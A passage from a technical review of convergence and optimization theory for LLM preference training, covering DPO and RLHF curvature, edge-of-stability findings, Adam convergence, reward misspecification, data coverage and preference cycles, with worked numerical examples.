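| 1 | 50 | 25 | $1.4\times10^{65}$ | $7\times10^{-66}$ |

The exact second derivative never exceeds $\beta^2$ in this model, so a step size of 100 is safe in the first three rows and a step size of 1 is safe in the last. The reward-learning theorem also uses a much smaller step size than necessary. For reward parameters of length at most $F$, its step size is $e^{-2F}$, which is 0.000045 at $F=5$, although a step size of 1 is safe.

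For a language model, the exponential matters less than the network's own derivatives. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) bounds the DPO Hessian by assuming limits on the first and second derivatives of the margin. If $G$ and $H$ limit those of the log odds, the same argument gives

$$L\le\frac{\beta^2G^2}{4}+\beta H.$$

For the unembedding matrix alone, with two 500-token responses, hidden vectors of norm 64 and $\beta=0.1$, the worst-case $G$ is about 90,000 and the worst-case $H$ about a million. This makes $L$ about 20 million and the safe step size about $5\times10^{-8}$. For all the layers together, $G$ and $H$ are finite only if the weights are bounded.

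### The edge of stability

Textbook proofs base the step size $\eta$ on the curvature, but in full-batch training of neural networks, the curvature often adapts to the step size.

On a quadratic loss with curvature $\lambda$, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta\lambda$. If $\lambda>2/\eta$, the steps overshoot by more each time. The smoothness bound has the same threshold:

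$$f(\theta-\eta\nabla f)\le f(\theta)-\eta\Big(1-\frac{\eta L}{2}\Big)\|\nabla f\|^2.$$

The guaranteed decrease is zero at $L=2/\eta$. In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that the largest Hessian eigenvalue tends to rise during full-batch training until it is near $2/\eta$ and then hovers there. In this regime, called the edge of stability, the loss rises on some steps but keeps falling over longer periods. Taking smaller steps may not restore the guarantee, because the curvature can then rise further. It levels off near 200 at a step size of 0.01 and near 400 at 0.005.

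Training doesn't diverge, because real losses aren't quadratic. In the toy loss $\tfrac12yx^2$ with $y>0$, the curvature in the direction of $x$ is $y$, and the gradient in $y$ is $\tfrac12x^2$. Gradient descent therefore lowers $y$ faster when the oscillations in $x$ are larger, which makes the loss less sharp.

Language models train on small batches and usually with Adam, so the threshold changes. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, derive it for Adam with weight decay $\gamma$ and momentum $\beta_1$. The largest eigenvalue, after Adam's rescaling of the parameters, should level off at

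$$\Big(\frac2\eta-\gamma\Big)\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}.$$

With $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\eta=0.001$, this is about 38,000. For mini-batch training, *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) explains that full-batch curvature alone can mislead, and measures curvature along the noisy update. *The Road Taken* (2026) finds systematic departures from the standard threshold across families of optimizers and proposes a corrected measure that largely removes them.

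In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) report the most extensive test on language models, covering over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 pretraining runs of models with 43 to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation and simulated training at various step sizes. The simulation diverged at every step size, because negative curvature in even one direction makes the approximation decrease without limit. After they added enough curvature to cancel the negative curvature, the simulation in one example stayed stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual step size and diverged at 1.2 times.

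Many but not all runs trained at this edge. The smallest model was there for much of training at batch sizes of 512 and 1,024, but less often at 256. A large enough cut in the learning rate made training stable for the rest of the run, while after smaller cuts the edge could return. At a very high peak learning rate of 0.04, the actual step was about ten times the estimated critical step, and the final loss was worse.

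### Measurements after pretraining

Curvature measurements on large models are rare partly because they need second derivatives, which fast attention code often doesn't support. Kalra and colleagues avoid second derivatives by finding how far the model can move along its next update before the loss rises, which takes five or six evaluations of the loss. They found that sharpness kept rising in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model during pretraining and the later stage on specialised data. In smaller models trained with Adam, sharpness rose again as the learning rate decayed.

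Fine-tuning therefore probably starts from a sharp point, but takes much smaller steps than pretraining. Whether it reaches the edge depends on which effect is larger, which the pretraining results don't show. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026), a study of supervised fine-tuning, also uses a proxy for sharpness that closely followed the true value in a 14-million-parameter model.

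For DPO, *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) measured curvature in the output layer of trained models. The largest eigenvalue was 149.6, far below the worst-case estimate of 20 million, although that estimate may assume different models and responses. Plain gradient descent on that layer would be stable up to a step size of about 0.013. The smallest eigenvalue was −143.1, so the loss was strongly non-convex even in the output layer. Both eigenvalues are averages from 1,000 training samples, and Cai and colleagues show that averaging the smallest eigenvalue over batches makes it look more negative than it is for the full dataset.

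The curvature of the DPO loss may also fall during training. Both terms of its Hessian contain factors that shrink as margins grow. At a margin of 5, for example, $\sigma(-z)$ is 75 times smaller than at the start. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) concludes that the loss flattens and that training may stagnate. *LSC-DPO* (2026) responds with an update rule that regulates this factor. But neither argument bounds the network's derivatives, which could grow at the same time.

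The reinforcement learning evidence comes from DQN and C51, two algorithms that learn the values of actions. *Investigating the Edge of Stability Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found a strong edge-of-stability effect in DQN but not in C51, which uses a cross-entropy loss. Because the two algorithms differed, the result can't be assumed to apply to PPO on language models without measuring it there.

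### Weaker smoothness and enforced bounds

One reply is to let curvature grow with the gradient. Zhang, He and colleagues (2020), in *Why Gradient Clipping Accelerates Training*, assume

$$\|\nabla^2f\|\le L_0+L_1\|\nabla f\|.$$

The function $e^x$ satisfies this condition with $L_0=0$ and $L_1=1$, although no single smoothness constant works for it. Under this condition, gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a chosen limit, provably reaches a stationary point and can be much faster than fixed-step gradient descent.

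The two-weight network violates even this condition. At $a=0$ and $b=B$, its gradient has length $B/2$ and its curvature is about $B^2/4$, the square of that length, so no fixed $L_0$ and $L_1$ satisfy the condition for every $B$.

Clipping can also change the average direction of training when gradients are noisy. Suppose three equally likely examples have gradients of −1, −1 and +3, which average $+1/3$. Clipping each to a length of 1 changes the average to $-1/3$, so training moves in the wrong direction on average. Proofs for clipped stochastic gradients therefore require either noise that is small, symmetric or otherwise controlled, or a clipping limit that grows during training.

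Projection onto a ball, as in the theorem of Nika and colleagues, ensures that every continuous quantity has a maximum, but for a deep network that maximum can be very large. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih note that the input Lipschitz constant of a fully connected network is at most the product of its layers' norms. For 32 layers of norm 2, this bound is about 4.3 billion.

PPO's clipping removes the incentive to raise a good action's probability once the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$ exceeds a limit such as 1.2, but a single update can still overshoot that limit. If an action is worse than average and its ratio is already high, the objective doesn't clip it. Even if every token in a 500-token response stays within the limit, the ratio for the whole response can reach $1.2^{500}\approx4\times10^{39}$. Clipping also creates points where the objective's gradient jumps, so the objective isn't smooth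 in the sense the proofs require.

Low-rank updates reduce the number of trainable directions but do not limit how far the weights can move along them. LoRA's weight update is a product of two trainable matrices, which is one source of unbounded curvature. Freezing one matrix would remove this source by making the update linear in the other, but it would not remove the curvature of the layers above.

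### From gradient descent to Adam

Most theorems about preference optimization analyse gradient descent or natural policy gradient, while developers usually train with Adam. Adam divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of its square, so with standard settings a parameter moves at most about 3.2 times the learning rate per step. At a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, a common choice for DPO, 1,000 steps can change each parameter by at most 0.0016. But in a model with 7 billion parameters, the total distance can reach 130, so this limit doesn't keep the parameters within a small ball around their starting point.

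Adam can fail even on convex problems. Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2018), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, use the same pattern as the clipping example, in which there is one large gradient in one direction for every two small ones in the other. If Adam's memory of past squared gradients is short, its updates depend on little more than the sign of each gradient, and the parameter moves to the worst point of its range. For any fixed settings in the usual range, they construct a stochastic convex problem on which Adam doesn't converge to the optimum.

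In *A Simple Convergence Proof of Adam and Adagrad*, Défossez, Bottou and colleagues (2020) prove that Adam converges if the loss is smooth, the stochastic gradients are bounded, and Adam's memory lengthens with the planned number of steps $T$. The average squared gradient is at most of order $d\log T/\sqrt T$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. With 7 billion parameters and constants of 1, this bound falls below 1 only after about $10^{23}$ steps.

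*Convergence of Adam Under Relaxed Assumptions* (Li, Rakhlin and Jadbabaie, 2023) drops the assumption of bounded gradients. It assumes instead that curvature grows more slowly than the square of the gradient and that the noise is limited. Under these assumptions, Adam brings the gradient's length below $\epsilon$ in on the order of $\epsilon^{-4}$ steps. The two-weight network just fails this curvature condition too, because its curvature grows exactly as the square of the gradient. Both theorems guarantee only a small gradient, so for a non-convex preference loss they establish only the first of the four promises.

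## If training converges, does it reach the right policy?

If an optimizer finds the exact minimum of a preference loss, curvature and step sizes no longer matter. The resulting policy may still not be the intended one, because the assumptions of realizability, coverage and Bradley–Terry preferences can each fail even at that minimum.

### DPO as a projection

Suppose labellers compare each pair of responses so often that the share of wins equals the true preference probability. The DPO loss for a pair is then the entropy of the labels plus the KL divergence between the true and the predicted win probability. The policy can't change the entropy, so for a single prompt, minimising the DPO loss means solving

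$$\min_{r\in\mathcal R_\Pi}\;\sum_{i<j} n_{ij}\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(\sigma(r^*_i-r^*_j)\,\Big\|\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)\Big).$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between responses $i$ and $j$, and $\mathcal R_\Pi$ contains every implicit reward that the policy class can express. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee) describes this as a projection of the true reward onto $\mathcal R_\Pi$. If $\mathcal R_\Pi$ contains the true reward, the minimum is zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise every reward in $\mathcal R_\Pi$ is wrong about some pair, and the counts determine which errors are penalized most.

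A policy with $d$ parameters can only reach a surface of at most $d$ dimensions, in a space with one dimension for every prompt-response pair. The true reward therefore lies on that surface only in special cases.

### Three responses and one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues show what can go wrong with one prompt, three responses and a policy with a single parameter:

$$\pi_\theta=\frac{1}{1+e^\theta+e^{-\theta}}\,\big(e^{\theta},\;e^{-\theta},\;1\big).$$

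The reference policy has $\theta=0$ and gives each response a probability of one third. The true rewards are 2, 3 and 1, so the second response is best. Up to a shared constant, the implicit rewards are $\beta\theta$, $-\beta\theta$ and 0. The policy can therefore make the first response more likely than the third only by making the second less likely than the third.

| Comparison | True lead | Implicit lead | Value of $\beta\theta$ that fits |
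|---|---|---|---|
| First over third | 1 | $\beta\theta$ | 1 |
| Second over third | 2 | $-\beta\theta$ | −2 |
| Second over first | 1 | $-2\beta\theta$ | −0.5 |

If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO ends near $\theta=1/\beta$. The first response becomes the most likely, and the best one becomes less likely than before training.

RLHF with the same policy class and the true reward moves the other way. Near $\theta=0$, the average reward is about $2-\theta/3$ and the KL divergence is about $\theta^2/3$. The objective is therefore about

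$$2-\frac{\theta}{3}-\frac{\beta\theta^2}{3},$$

which is largest at $\theta=-1/(2\beta)$. The exact results for two values of $\beta$ are:

| Policy | $\theta$ | First | Second | Third | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 2.00 |
| DPO, $\beta=10$ | 0.1 | 36.7% | 30.1% | 33.2% | 1.97 |
| RLHF, $\beta=10$ | −0.053 | 31.6% | 35.1% | 33.3% | 2.02 |
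| DPO, $\beta=1$ | 1 | 66.5% | 9.0% | 24.5% | 1.85 |
| RLHF, $\beta=1$ | −1.0 | 9.1% | 66.4% | 24.5% | 2.42 |

The general argument of Gopalan and colleagues replaces the implicit reward and the RLHF objective with approximations around the reference policy, which are accurate when $\beta$ is large enough to keep the policy close to the reference. At $\beta=10$ the approximate formula gives $\theta=-0.05$, close to the exact value. At $\beta=1$ it gives −0.5, half the exact value. The directions in this example don't depend on the approximation, though, because the average reward is below 2 for every positive $\theta$.

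The reversal does need lopsided data. DPO moves the wrong way only if

$$n_{13}>2n_{12}+1.65\,n_{23}.$$

If labellers compared each of the other pairs 100 times, they would have to compare the first and third responses more than 365 times. Independent draws from the uniform reference policy would produce all three pairs equally often, and DPO would then end at $\theta=-0.43/\beta$, which improves on the reference. But many preference datasets contain responses from other models, so this balance is not guaranteed.

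### Adding the missing dimensions

Gopalan and colleagues' proposed fix, AuxDPO, uses the fact that many rewards lead RLHF to the same policy. In the local approximation, adding $\delta$ to the reward leaves the RLHF optimum unchanged if $\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\delta(y)\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)]=0$. In the example, this means $\delta$ is the same for the first two responses.

AuxDPO therefore gives each response an extra trainable number $\delta$, subject to this constraint, and adds it to the implicit reward in the loss. With $\beta\theta=-0.5$ and $\delta$ values of 1.5, 1.5 and 0, all three predicted leads are correct. The counts no longer affect the result, and training reaches the local RLHF solution, though that solution is still a poor approximation at $\beta=1$.

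The practical version has extra numbers only for the responses in the dataset, and replaces the constraint with a penalty. If the gradients of those responses are linearly independent, which is possible when the model has more parameters than the dataset has responses, only $\delta=0$ satisfies the constraint exactly. Any benefit then depends on the penalty allowing some violation of the constraint.

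Training Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, raised its accuracy on the MMLU-Pro knowledge test from 25.4% to 39.3% with AuxDPO, but only to 27.1% with DPO. This supports AuxDPO, but doesn't establish that misspecification caused DPO's lower score.

### Reward models and policies of different capacity

RLHF represents the reward and the policy separately, so either can be the weak part. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the methods with exact optimization and unlimited data, and score each policy by the penalised objective with the true reward:

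| Reward class contains the true reward | Policy class contains the intended policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both reach the intended policy |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best policy in the class; DPO can do worse |
| No | Yes | DPO reaches the intended policy; RLHF can do worse |
| No | No | The methods tie if both classes express the same rewards; otherwise either can win |

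When only the policy class is too small, RLHF does better than DPO because it maximises the objective that defines the best policy, while DPO minimises an error in predicting comparisons. This gap can exist without the lopsided counts of the previous example, even when the pairs come from the reference policy. Online DPO, which draws new pairs during training, can't always close the gap, even with a sampler designed to imitate the RLHF objective. But if the policy and reward classes are both too small and express the same rewards, online DPO can beat both RLHF and ordinary DPO in some problems, because the new pairs shift the approximation error away from responses that matter.

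There is a reason to expect the policy to be the weak part. A reward model scores a finished response, whereas a policy must choose each token according to what is likely to follow. The intended policy multiplies the reference probability of a token by $e^{q^*/\beta}$, where, for a token that doesn't end the response,

$$q^*=\beta\log\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r^*/\beta}\big]$$

and the average is over the reference policy's ways of finishing. Suppose a first token leads to a correct answer, with reward 1, in 1% of these continuations and to an answer with reward 0 in the rest. Then $q^*$ is 0.54 at $\beta=0.1$ and 0.017 at $\beta=1$. The reward of the finished answer depends on neither $\beta$ nor the reference policy, but the number the policy must represent depends on both.

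*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) proposes a related hypothesis, that verifying an answer can be simpler than generating it and that simpler reward functions take fewer samples to learn. Shi and colleagues construct a case where this is true. The true reward of the first of two tokens depends on only $k$ of $d$ features, but the corresponding DPO target depends on all $d$. With $n$ comparisons, the squared error of a suitable reward estimator is at most of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, while DPO's is at least of order $d/n$. If the constants are 1, $k=10$, $d=4{,}096$ and $n=10{,}000$, these bounds are 0.09 and 0.41. With the same constants, $k$ and $d$, the bounds no longer show an advantage for reward learning above about 200,000 comparisons.

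Their experiments with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) fit the predictions. An existing harmlessness classifier served as the true reward. With half of the policy's layers frozen, RLHF that used this classifier directly outperformed online DPO. Online DPO did better when the whole policy was trainable but only the reward model's output layer and last block were.

Large models may be expressive enough for realizability to hold approximately. Yang and colleagues assume this, expecting the approximation error to be small for overparameterised networks. The GPT-2 experiments don't rule this out, because they restrict capacity on purpose. But a model's ability to fit 100,000 comparisons is weak evidence for realizability, which also concerns responses that nobody compared.

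### Is the equivalence of DPO and RLHF conditional?

The main theorem of Yang and colleagues gives a different condition for equivalence. It states that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective if and only if every pair in the dataset satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}>-\frac{r^*(x,y_w)-r^*(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

The condition comes from the closed-form RLHF solution, which takes the reference policy's log odds of the better response over the worse one and adds the better response's true reward lead divided by $\beta$. If the reference log odds are −20, the lead is 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the result is −10. The optimal RLHF policy still makes the worse response about 22,000 times as likely as the better one.

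The proof doesn't establish that the condition is necessary for DPO and RLHF to be equivalent. It takes one pair that violates the condition, raises the policy's log odds of the preferred response, and shows that the DPO loss falls below its value at the RLHF optimum. But the calculation assumes the preferred response wins every comparison, and under that assumption the loss falls whether or not the condition holds. If the labels instead follow the Bradley–Terry model, the expected loss is lowest when the reward difference implied by the policy equals the true one. DPO and RLHF then have the same optimum for any reference policy, provided the policy is tabular and the data cover all responses.

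The condition does determine whether this shared optimum makes the better response more likely than the worse one, so a policy can be exactly the intended one and still rank a pair wrongly. This ranking is a crude measure of quality for whole responses, because extra length alone can lower a response's log probability by 300. At $\beta=0.1$, such a response would need a reward lead of more than 30 to satisfy the condition.

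Yang and colleagues use the extra margin in CPO to make the policy rank the preferred response above the other. Choosing a margin that guarantees this ranking requires knowing the true reward differences or a conservative bound on them. Where the margin changes the ranking, CPO reaches a different policy from the one standard RLHF is meant to find. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, Llama 3 8B Instruct won 32.6% of comparisons after CPO and 28.9% after DPO, with 90% intervals of about two points either way.

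### Responses that the data don't cover

Even when the reward is realizable, DPO can minimize its loss with the wrong policy if some responses never appear in the data. Song and colleagues consider three responses, one of which has zero probability under the reference policy. If a policy's implicit reward is too low by 0.01 on both of the others, the errors cancel in every comparison and the DPO loss is still at its minimum. At $\beta=0.1$, however, both probabilities are too low by a factor of $e^{-0.1}$, and the missing 9.5% goes to the response with zero reference probability. The KL divergence from the reference policy is then infinite, so the penalised objective is $-\infty$.

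This result is weaker for language models because their softmax gives every response a positive probability. If the reference policy gives the uncovered response a probability of $10^{-30}$, that response contributes about 6 to the KL divergence, which lowers the penalised objective by 0.6. Gopalan and colleagues also question whether DPO would return such a policy, though the construction shows that the DPO loss doesn't rule it out.

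RLHF can rule it out because it measures the KL divergence on samples from the policy itself. If learned rewards lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, moving away from the reference policy can gain at most $2R'$ in reward. The optimal policy can't score worse than the reference policy, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

Song and colleagues use this to separate DPO from RLHF. Let $\varepsilon$ be the mean squared error, on the reference policy's responses, of the reward that RLHF learns or that DPO implies. DPO's shortfall in the penalised objective is at most of order $C\sqrt\varepsilon$, where $C$ is the global coverage constant. For RLHF, the same bound holds with a coverage constant defined only over policies within the KL distance above.

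In the one-parameter example, DPO fails even though coverage is perfect, with $C=3$. This is consistent with the DPO bound, which requires a small $\varepsilon$ that the policy class can't achieve. Global coverage is therefore sufficient only when the implicit reward is also accurate.

The RLHF bound can also be uninformative. With $R'=5$ and $\beta=0.1$, the permitted KL distance is 100. A policy within that distance can give half its probability to a response with probability $e^{-200}$ under the reference policy, so the local constant is at least $10^{86}$. The separation also depends on bounded rewards. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail in the same way if the reward model gave the uncovered response an unlimited reward, but they note that developers clip and normalise rewards in practice.

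### Controlling the policy where there are no labels

The same paper proposes a fix, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which keeps the DPO loss but adds a KL penalty measured on fresh responses from the current policy. These responses don't need labels. On a summarisation task with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, switching from DPO to HyPO lowered the KL divergence from 44.9 to 27.1 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 42.2% to 46.4%. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5%.

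The penalty can still permit very large probability ratios, because KL depends only on their logarithm. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure coverage of a policy by the average ratio itself:

$$\mathcal C^\pi=\mathbb E_\pi\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Suppose a policy gives a response 1% probability, a million times as much as before. This adds only 0.14 to the KL divergence but 10,000 to $\mathcal C^\pi$. A penalty on the ratio therefore discourages the policy from relying on responses about which the data contain almost no information.

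Their method, $\chi$PO, adds such a penalty with a one-line change to DPO, replacing $\log\rho$ with $\rho+\log\rho$, where $\rho=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. When either expression equals 10, $\rho$ is about 22,000 in DPO but only about 8 in $\chi$PO.

Huang and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons $\chi$PO needs to compete with a given policy depends on how well the data cover that policy. This is a much weaker requirement than covering every policy in the class. The theorem doesn't guarantee that $\chi$PO will find a good response that the reference policy almost never gives. It also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the policy class contains the solution of the modified objective, so it doesn't address misspecification.

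Huang and colleagues also examine a popular alternative, which combines DPO with an ordinary supervised loss on reference responses. Earlier proofs of a similar guarantee for this method assumed a convex policy class. A language model's policy class isn't convex, and Huang and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail without convexity.

### The base model as a computational limit

Collecting comparisons during training keeps the data up to date with the policy, but the algorithm still has to find good responses. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) separates the number of reward labels an algorithm needs from the number of responses it must sample. Let $C_{\text{cov}}$ be the coverage constant for the optimal penalised policy alone, defined as the largest ratio of its probabilities to those of the reference policy.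 For loglinear policies, an algorithm that explores deliberately can reach a shortfall of $\varepsilon$ with only about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ reward labels, regardless of $C_{\text{cov}}$. Online DPO explores only by sampling its current policy, so in the worst case the number of labels it needs grows with $C_{\text{cov}}$, up to a limit of $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$.

Deliberate exploration doesn't remove the need for computation. In the hard case, one hidden response has a high reward. An algorithm can search through directions in the $d$-dimensional parameter space, which takes exponential time, or sample the reference policy until the response appears. Foster and colleagues prove that, with rewards of range 1, any algorithm either requests labels for at least an eighth as many responses as exist or draws a number of samples of order

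$$\min\big\{e^{\beta^2d/2},\;e^{1/(2\beta)},\;C_{\text{cov}}\big\}.$$

At $\beta=0.1$ this is at most about 150, which is no obstacle. At $\beta=0.02$ with 125,000 features, it can reach $7\times10^{10}$. The theorem concerns the worst case and lets the algorithm learn about responses only by sampling them, so it doesn't rule out faster training on easier problems.

SpannerSampling reduces the number of labels by using more computation for sampling. It draws many pairs from the reference policy and requests rewards only when a pair's features differ in a direction that earlier pairs haven't covered. The number of samples is polynomial in $C_{\text{cov}}$, but the number of labels doesn't depend on it. If the optimal policy has a suitable token-by-token form, another algorithm that explores token by token needs only token-level coverage. For 100 tokens, each with a coverage ratio of 2, sequence-level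 coverage is about $10^{30}$, but token-level coverage is 2.

Pretraining may provide much of the required coverage. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study the probability that a response from the data distribution $\pi_D$ is at least $N$ times less likely under the trained model $\hat\pi$:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N=\Pr_{y\sim\pi_D}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right].$$

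Best-of-$N$ sampling, which draws about $N$ responses and keeps the best, works if and only if $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is small. The usual bound on $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ uses the KL divergence, which adds up over tokens. With a divergence of 0.01 per token and 500 tokens, that bound guarantees $\mathrm{Cov}_N\le10\%$ only for $N$ above $10^{22}$.

Chen and colleagues prove that next-token training improves coverage without this dependence on length. In a graph-reasoning task, the final KL divergence grew in proportion to sequence length, but coverage didn't get worse. Coverage sometimes declined during training while the KL divergence improved, so the checkpoint with the lowest loss wasn't always the best starting point.

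This result makes good base-model coverage plausible when the pretraining data contain successful answers to the task. It assumes that the model class contains the data distribution, and it applies to most responses from that distribution. DPO's global condition must hold for every possible response, so even excellent pretraining does not satisfy it.

### Preferences that no reward can represent

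So far we have assumed that a true reward exists. Suppose instead that one labeller ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is a Condorcet cycle, which no reward can reproduce.

If every pair is compared equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward, so it predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, although the true rate is 67%. Its loss is 0.693, the minimum for a Bradley–Terry model, while a model that fits the pairwise probabilities directly could reach 0.637. Tabular DPO therefore returns the reference policy, even with unlimited data and perfect coverage.

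Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward can reproduce the majority's ordering if and only if the majority's preferences contain no cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The Bradley–Terry model also constrains the win rates. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the model requires A to beat C 88% of the time. If A actually beats C 73% of the time, there is no cycle, but no Bradley–Terry reward fits all three rates.

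Liu and colleagues prove that preference cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. They assume at least three labellers, each with a strict ranking drawn from a random model with bounded weights, and show that the probability of having no cycle falls exponentially in a power of the number of responses. With three labellers and three responses, and all rankings equally likely, the probability of a cycle is only 1 in 18. Their result includes cycles among responses that a good policy would never give, so by itself it doesn't show that a trained model behaves badly.

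Their result about the best response is more relevant. In the same model, the probability that one response beats every other by a majority falls roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ for three labellers and $n$ responses, and closer to $1/n$ for many labellers. The result assumes random rankings in which no option dominates strongly enough, which is more plausible for matters of taste than for a question with one correct answer.

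Nash learning from human feedback drops the reward and models the probability that one response beats another. The target is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies, each trained to produce the preferred response. At equilibrium, neither policy can improve by changing alone. In the three-response cycle, the equilibrium gives each response a probability of one third. Liu and colleagues prove that the equilibrium mixes several responses exactly when no single response beats all the others. In that case, RLHF with a vanishing penalty still tends to settle on one response.

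Nash learning, however, needs data about more than one policy, because showing that a policy is hard to beat requires knowing how it fares against policies that might beat it. Huang and colleagues prove that $\chi$PO's single-policy guarantee is impossible for general preferences. Their self-play version has a guarantee under a local coverage condition, which is stronger than covering one policy but much weaker than covering all of them.

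## Do the proved rates and rankings match measured training?

A convergence theorem can make three kinds of predictions about real training: a rate, such as how many steps cut the error tenfold; an ordering, such as which of two samplers trains faster; or an endpoint, the policy that training approaches. A theorem can be wrong about one and right about another. For example, two predicted rates can both be off by a factor of a thousand and still rank the methods correctly.

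### The DPO rate in real numbers

Nika and colleagues bound the DPO error after $t$ steps by a constant times $\frac1\beta(1-\frac\beta n)^t$. Suppose there are 60,000 comparisons, about as many as in the commonly used version of UltraFeedback, and $\beta=0.1$. If the constant is 1, a tenfold reduction takes

$$t\approx\frac n\beta\ln 10=600{,}000\times2.3\approx1.4\text{ million}$$

steps, each a full pass over the data. One epoch at a batch size of 64 is about 940 minibatch steps, which together process as many comparisons as a single full-batch step. Even 940 full-batch steps would lower the bound by only 0.16%.

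A run that fits its data within an epoch doesn't contradict this theorem, which only sets an upper limit on the error. But the bound gives no reason to expect fast training either, and its dependence on $n$ comes from the proof rather than from DPO. Copying every comparison once doubles $n$, so the bound allows twice as many steps, but the average loss and the path of gradient descent don't change. For a single pair with 60,000 labels, 73% of them for the same response, and a feature difference of length 1, a step size of $1/\beta^2$ cuts the squared error tenfold in about five steps. The number of steps would be the same for any number of labels with that split.

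Other theorems look far too fast when their constants are 1:

| Theorem | Kind of step | Steps for a tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nika and colleagues, DPO | Full-batch gradient | 1.4 million |
| Nika and colleagues, reward model | Full-batch gradient | 138,000 |
| Nika and colleagues, policy stage of RLHF | Exact update resembling natural policy gradient | 2.3 |
| Shi and colleagues, DPO with uniform pairs | Exact gradient over all pairs of responses | 4.3 |

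The two DPO rates differ by a factor of about 300,000, though they measure error differently and assume different policy classes. Neither implies a run length close to that of real training.

### How runs stop

Developers usually choose the length of a run in advance instead of waiting for the gradient to vanish. In their language-model experiments, Shi and colleagues trained for three rounds of two epochs each, or about 3,750 updates with 10,000 prompts and 16 comparisons per update. The average reward of their method on test prompts was −2.32 at the start, −1.49 after the second round and −0.90 after the third. The third round raised the reward by 0.59, more than the average of 0.42 per round over the first two, so training stopped while the policy was still improving.

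Training accuracy can level off much earlier than quality. Lewis Tunstall and colleagues reported in 2023 that their Zephyr model ranked nearly all its DPO training pairs correctly after one epoch but scored best on chat benchmarks after three. For RLHF, OpenAI trained the InstructGPT policies on 256,000 sampled responses in about 500 batches.

A loss curve can flatten at the end of training even if the model hasn't converged. Many schedules lower the learning rate to almost zero by a planned final step, so the parameters barely move even if the gradient is still large.

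### Do faster samplers train better policies?

The theorems of Shi and colleagues predict that a mixed sampler, which favours pairs where the sigmoid is flat, converges faster than a uniform one. In simulations with 20 responses, the mixed samplers outperformed the uniform one by a wide margin with exact gradients and still outperformed it with noisy ones. The theorems require rewards between 0 and 1, but the simulated rewards were drawn from a standard normal distribution and typically spanned almost 4 units. The predicted ranking can evidently hold even when that assumption is violated.

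They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Safe-RLHF, a dataset about safe and helpful answers, and a 3-billion-parameter model on a set of prompts called Iterative-Prompt. An existing reward model labelled each pair with a Bradley–Terry probability, which is close to what the theorems assume. The same reward model also decided the win rates against the starting model on 2,000 test prompts:

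| Method | Corresponding sampler in the theory | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla DPO | Uniform | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| On-policy DPO | Uniform | 78.3% | 83.5% |
| Current policy against reference policy | Tilted part of the mixture | 78.7% | 82.1% |
| Proposed sampler | Mixture | 80.7% | 84.4% |

The proposed sampler beat vanilla DPO by 7.4 points on Safe-RLHF and by 5.4 on Iterative-Prompt. On-policy DPO also beat vanilla DPO, by 5.0 and 4.5 points, although the theorem gives them the same rate. Shi and colleagues explain on-policy DPO's advantage with a separate argument that a policy's shortfall depends mostly on reward errors for responses that the current or the optimal policy is likely to give. The proposed sampler beat on-policy DPO by 2.4 points on Safe-RLHF and by 0.9 on Iterative-Prompt, but the latter is less than the standard deviation of 1.7 across three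 random seeds.

The order also changed during training. After the second round on Iterative-Prompt, the method that compares the current policy with the reference policy led the proposed sampler, 80.3% to 77.7%. If faster convergence explained the final ranking, the proposed sampler should have led early.

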